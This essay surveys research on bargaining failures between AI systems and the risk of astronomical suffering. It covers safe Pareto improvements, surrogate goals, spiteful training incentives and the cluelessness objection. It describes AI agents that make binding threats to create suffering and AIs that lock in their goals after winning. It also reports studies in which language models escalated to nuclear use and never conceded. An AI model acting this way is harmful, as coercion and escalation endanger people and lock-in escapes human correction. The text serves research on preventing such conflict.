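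The result depends on several assumptions. The agents must know the payoffs, read each other's programs exactly and commit independently. They must also be able to verify how the other program would have responded to different commitments. An agent that expects to do equally well with or without renegotiation must choose to renegotiate. Each agent must also be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

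The last assumption is probably the hardest to defend. The argument for it is that punishing a willing partner gains nothing, because it disqualifies the punisher from the better outcome. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents might rely on cruder information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because they fear that using more detail would let others exploit them. An agent that refuses to use SPIs might then bargain harder against everyone who accepts them.

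CLR's agenda also reports a flaw in the published algorithm, which the researcher Lukas Finnveden helped identify. The algorithm offers the fallback to any program of the right general type, so an opponent can renegotiate more aggressively at little risk. Making the offer conditional seems to solve the problem, but CLR has not yet confirmed this formally.

Some SPIs might work without such detailed inspection. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied promises that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. In disarmament, for example, a player promises not to take certain actions. The players can also agree to play a substitute game and let its result determine the outcome of the real one.

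### Why agents might not use SPIs

An SPI improves the outcome for any given set of demands, but it might also lead the agents to demand more. In the 40–60 game, demanding 60 was originally worthwhile for A only if it was more than 50% confident that B would demand 40. If an SPI raises each agent's payoff from a clash to 35, that threshold falls to about 33%. If the payoff rises to the floor of 40, A never does worse by demanding 60 than by demanding 40. Both agents might then always demand 60 and get 40 each, when more moderate demands could have given them 50 each.

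An agent that foresees this might refuse to take part, so the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is looking for conditions that would reassure it. Under *participation independence*, A makes the same demand whether or not B joins the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, A makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that B would refuse to join. An agent that would otherwise have demanded 50% could demand 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to join, which would meet the first condition but not the second. CLR has not settled which condition agents would insist on.

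The agents might also disagree about which SPI to use. Many outcomes are better for both than a destructive war, and each agent may hold out for the one it likes best, which recreates the original bargaining problem. The floor that DiGiovanni and colleagues established limits the losses from this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. A newer post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists signalling aggressiveness as another obstacle.

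Early decisions could also rule out SPIs before anyone has considered them. An AI or its developers might hastily make a crude commitment that conflicts with one. Even a sensible safety rule could do this. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve a change. The AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that would draw threats away from what it really cares about. CLR suggests an exception for this case and thinks it would add little risk of misalignment.

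CLR expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but it isn't confident enough to rely on this, so it plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule SPIs out, fail to suggest SPIs when they would clearly help, or misunderstand how they work. The tests will start with conversations and progress to negotiations between AI agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives further guidance on how to run them and which responses to count as clear failures.

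The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no results. The April agenda includes only the informal observation that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial background material. CLR thinks clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well findings about current models will apply to future ones.

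## Could such conflict cause astronomical suffering, and how likely is it?

A failed bargain between AI systems might waste resources without hurting anyone. It would cause astronomical suffering only if one party responded by harming something the other values, that harm included the suffering of sentient beings, technology made the harm vast, and nobody could stop it.

Counting the failed bargain, there are five conditions. If each had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. At 20% each, it would be about 0.03%. These numbers only illustrate how sensitive the result is to the assumed chances, since no conflict of this kind has happened and there are no records from which to estimate the real probabilities.

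### Why an agent might threaten what it doesn't care about

Suppose A wants 20 points from B. A is indifferent to suffering, but B wants sentient beings to fare well. B might concede a great deal to stop A from creating millions of minds in agony, but it would concede nothing to stop A from scrapping A's own equipment. Because a threat works by targeting what the victim cares about, A can have reason to threaten suffering despite being indifferent to it.

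If B refuses to comply, A gains nothing by carrying out the threat. B can foresee this, so it would ignore a threat that A could withdraw. A therefore binds itself in advance, for example by building a successor that will act automatically unless B complies. If B complies, nobody suffers. But B might refuse because it doubts that the threat is binding, or because it has already bound itself never to give in. The successor then carries out the threat, using A's resources to produce an outcome that A never wanted and B most wanted to avoid. Clifton likewise attributes executed threats to private information and miscoordination.

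A threat to create suffering can work only if at least one party cares about suffering. If neither does, any suffering would be a side effect of the fighting.

### From harm to astronomical harm

DiGiovanni bases the claim about scale on space settlement and the ease of copying AI systems. A settled universe might contain far more sentient beings than Earth does now, many of them digital minds. He cites factory farming as a precedent for a single development greatly increasing suffering. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. This shows that technology can multiply suffering, but it is weak evidence about deliberate harm in a conflict, because farmers don't harm animals to coerce anyone.

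Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. DiGiovanni notes only that some theories of consciousness allow it, depending on how the minds work. If digital minds can't suffer, A could still use them to threaten B if B mistakenly believed they could, but carrying out the threat would cause no suffering. Suffering would then require biological beings, which are harder to create in large numbers.

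The last condition partly conflicts with the first. A has to bargain only because B has power, and B could use that power to interrupt the harm. The suffering would last only if A won outright or acted somewhere B couldn't reach. DiGiovanni argues that an AI that defeated its rivals could lock in its goals, since it would judge any proposed change to itself by its existing goals. But a victorious A would have little reason to keep causing suffering unless its threat bound it to continue or it wanted B to suffer.

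### Surrogate goals as a defence

A *surrogate goal* is meant to make threats harmless without preventing them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his business decisions. His rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could tell his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead.

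Suppose the agent refuses three threats in ten. Whichever threat Alice makes, she has the same chance of success and loses $100 after each refusal, but Bob no longer suffers from the advertisements. An AI that cares about sentient beings might similarly treat a threat to simulate clouds (Clifton's example of a harmless act) as seriously as a threat to create suffering.

The main difficulty is that Alice has to believe the agent cares about burnt money as much as it cares about Bob's business, although she knows that Bob doesn't. If she suspects that it would ignore the substitute threat, she will go back to the advertisements. Even if she believes it, she has no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this would also change how the agent responds to rivals who know nothing about the surrogate goal.

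Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios and older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They compared how often a model gave in to ordinary threats and to threats to burn money. Just explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model identified the threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version in a separate context, with no indication that the real threat was harmless.

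Further training of GPT-3.5 worked about as well on the threats as the three-step method but had larger side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the trained model's choices shifted by about 9%, compared with 1% to 5% for that method.

In these tests, the agent could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could also answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, it would be unclear what the matching response to burnt money should be. The tests also covered only the target of the threat, so they don't show whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal.

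### Preferences that make conflict more likely

Some agents' preferences would make them harder to bargain with, no matter what they could prove or promise. Clifton's examples of such preferences include spite, a taste for risk, and unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit.

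A taste for risk can eliminate the bargaining range. In the original 100-point example, a risk-neutral A would accept 50 points instead of fighting. Suppose A's satisfaction grows with the square of how far its score is above −10, the score it gets if it fights and loses. A would then want about 67 points to avoid fighting, and a B with the same taste for risk would want about 53. Together they want about 120 points, so no fixed split of the 100 can satisfy both, and only a binding lottery could.

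Training could produce spite without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent can give up 2 points to make its opponent lose 5. An agent rewarded for finishing ahead learns to do this, because it gains 3 points relative to its opponent, while one rewarded for its own score learns not to. Evolutionary game theorists have studied how similar pressures can favour spite in animals and people, and Clifton suggests they could also arise in AI training. He proposes finding and removing training environments that have this effect, provided the agents remain competitive.

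Human data is another possible source. An AI that learns from human choices might copy biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. DiGiovanni cites the vengeful messages from Bing's chatbot in 2023 as a sign that models can imitate such tendencies. But a model can imitate a vengeful tone without having a stable preference for revenge.

### Simulated nuclear crises

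Experiments with language models offer some evidence about how threats can escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of fictional nuclear powers in a simulation called Project Kahn. The models played 21 two-player games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

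At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited strikes, in 95% of games. Players threatened strategic nuclear attacks in 76%. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In one game, Gemini threatened to attack the other state's population centres, which at least resembles a threat to harm beings the opponent cares about.

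All-out nuclear war was rare. A player reached it three times, and two of these cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often under deadlines, in every such game compared with 17% of its open-ended games.

The rules may explain much of the escalation. The player that took the more forceful action gained territory, and one side's gain was the other's loss. The players could announce intentions but could not make binding agreements, so the simulation did not test whether they would accept an enforceable deal that benefited both.

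A smaller experiment suggests that goals could matter as much as the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players in a border crisis set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side was also given an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they could not identify what caused the escalation.

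Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models may learn to escalate because the published writing on nuclear strategy in their training data contains far more about threats and resolve than about how to de-escalate or accept defeat. They also argue that these games are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This limitation matters less for research on conflict between AI systems, although future systems might be trained differently and face real losses.

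The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less frequent escalation. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, not use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

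These rates are hard to compare with Payne's. His games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so even a rare choice had many chances to occur. The models in the larger study also gave inconsistent advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. This makes it difficult to predict what one of these models would do in a real crisis.

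### Would intent alignment prevent it?

An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its human principals want. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued in a 2022 sequence that intent alignment may not be sufficient to avoid such conflict, even though almost nobody wants astronomical suffering, and that it may not be necessary either.

Alignment may not be enough to prevent such conflict, because aligned systems can serve principals who disagree. If two systems each faithfully represent a different government, they still face private information, broken promises and clashing demands. Their principals might approve a reckless commitment without understanding it, or have no time to consider it. Clifton therefore suggests a manual for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. The aim is to keep early aligned systems from locking in catastrophic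 demands before anyone has worked out how they should bargain.

Developers might be able to prevent the worst conflicts without fully aligning an AI. For example, they could avoid training environments that reward spite, even if they couldn't make the AI share human values. This assumes that such limited control would last as the AI became more capable, which is uncertain if developers can't control its other goals.

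DiGiovanni accepts that alignment could help, since a misaligned AI might be especially willing to start a destructive conflict. But he thinks it could also backfire by giving cruel people control over a powerful technology. An almost successful attempt to make an AI care about suffering might even produce one that increases it. In 2019, OpenAI encountered a harmless version of this mistake when a bug caused a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them. Alignment might also make threats of suffering more useful, because an AI that represents humane people has a reason to give in to such threats. Progress on alignment would therefore not automatically remove the risk, though this does not make misaligned AI safer overall.

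### How likely is it?

The strongest reason for doubt is that hardly anyone would want this outcome. An AI would be indifferent to suffering under most goals it could have, and a war that causes suffering would waste resources the AI could use for something else. Even an AI willing to threaten suffering would usually prefer to get its way without carrying out the threat. There is also no direct evidence of s-risks. DiGiovanni himself thinks the worst of them are much less likely than human extinction, and he expected smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict.

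He argues that the risk could deserve priority despite its low probability because of its scale. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future with a million times as much suffering as today, the expected suffering would be a thousand times today's amount. This is a strong reason to reduce the risk on moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. On views that give comparable weight to creating happiness, preventing extinction could matter more, because extinction is more likely and would also rule out a good future.

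In 2023, DiGiovanni also considered research on preventing AI conflict neglected even compared with alignment research, so the most useful opportunities might still be available. But neglect is a reason to work on the problem only if the work can help, and people with other aims, such as reducing political polarisation, may already be doing some of what would reduce s-risks.

### Is the future too uncertain to guide action?

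The argument from scale requires a usable estimate of how an action would change the probability of disaster. The *cluelessness* objection is that an action's long-term effects may be too uncertain for anyone to tell whether it would do more good than harm. DiGiovanni discussed this objection in his guide and later co-wrote a paper that develops it. That paper, *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), argues that when evidence is this poor, people should use a range of probabilities rather than a single figure.

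They illustrate the problem with a donor who can either save a child from malaria, which is worth 10 points to that child, or grant another child's wish, which is worth 1. Future generations gain 50 points if resources last and lose 100 if they run out. If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%. If the donor saves the life, population growth might raise that chance to as much as 80%. The expected value is 6 points for granting the wish and between −60 and 15 for saving the life, so the donor can't tell which is better.

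Kollin and colleagues propose *bracketing*, which means setting aside the beneficiaries about whom the donor is clueless and deciding based on the rest. Only the two children then count, and saving the life wins by 10 points to 1. Bracketing favours near-term priorities because people are generally more clueless about the far future. Research on AI conflict seems vulnerable to this objection, since nobody knows whether better methods of commitment would prevent more harm than they caused.

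One possible reply, from DiGiovanni's guide, is that if AI could soon lock the world into a lasting state, people need to predict only how their actions would affect that event, not everything that follows. Kollin and colleagues answer that people could know which lasting states are better without knowing how to reach them. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for instance, could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Possibilities that nobody has thought of also make any narrow range of probabilities hard to defend.

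Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the far future, doubt that any plausible range of uncertainty would be wide enough to defeat their case. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, but their own proposal is also controversial because it can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They argue that careful planning can keep someone who follows the proposal from giving up value for nothing.

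DiGiovanni's guide also suggests equipping future people to act when they know more, such as by promoting norms against risking immense suffering. This requires less foresight, but someone still has to judge which norms would help.

Bracketing would still leave some reason to work on AI conflict. A war between AI systems could kill people alive today, and if someone could predictably make such a war less likely, that benefit would still count. The case for acting would then rest on those people's lives, whether or not the war might also cause astronomical suffering.
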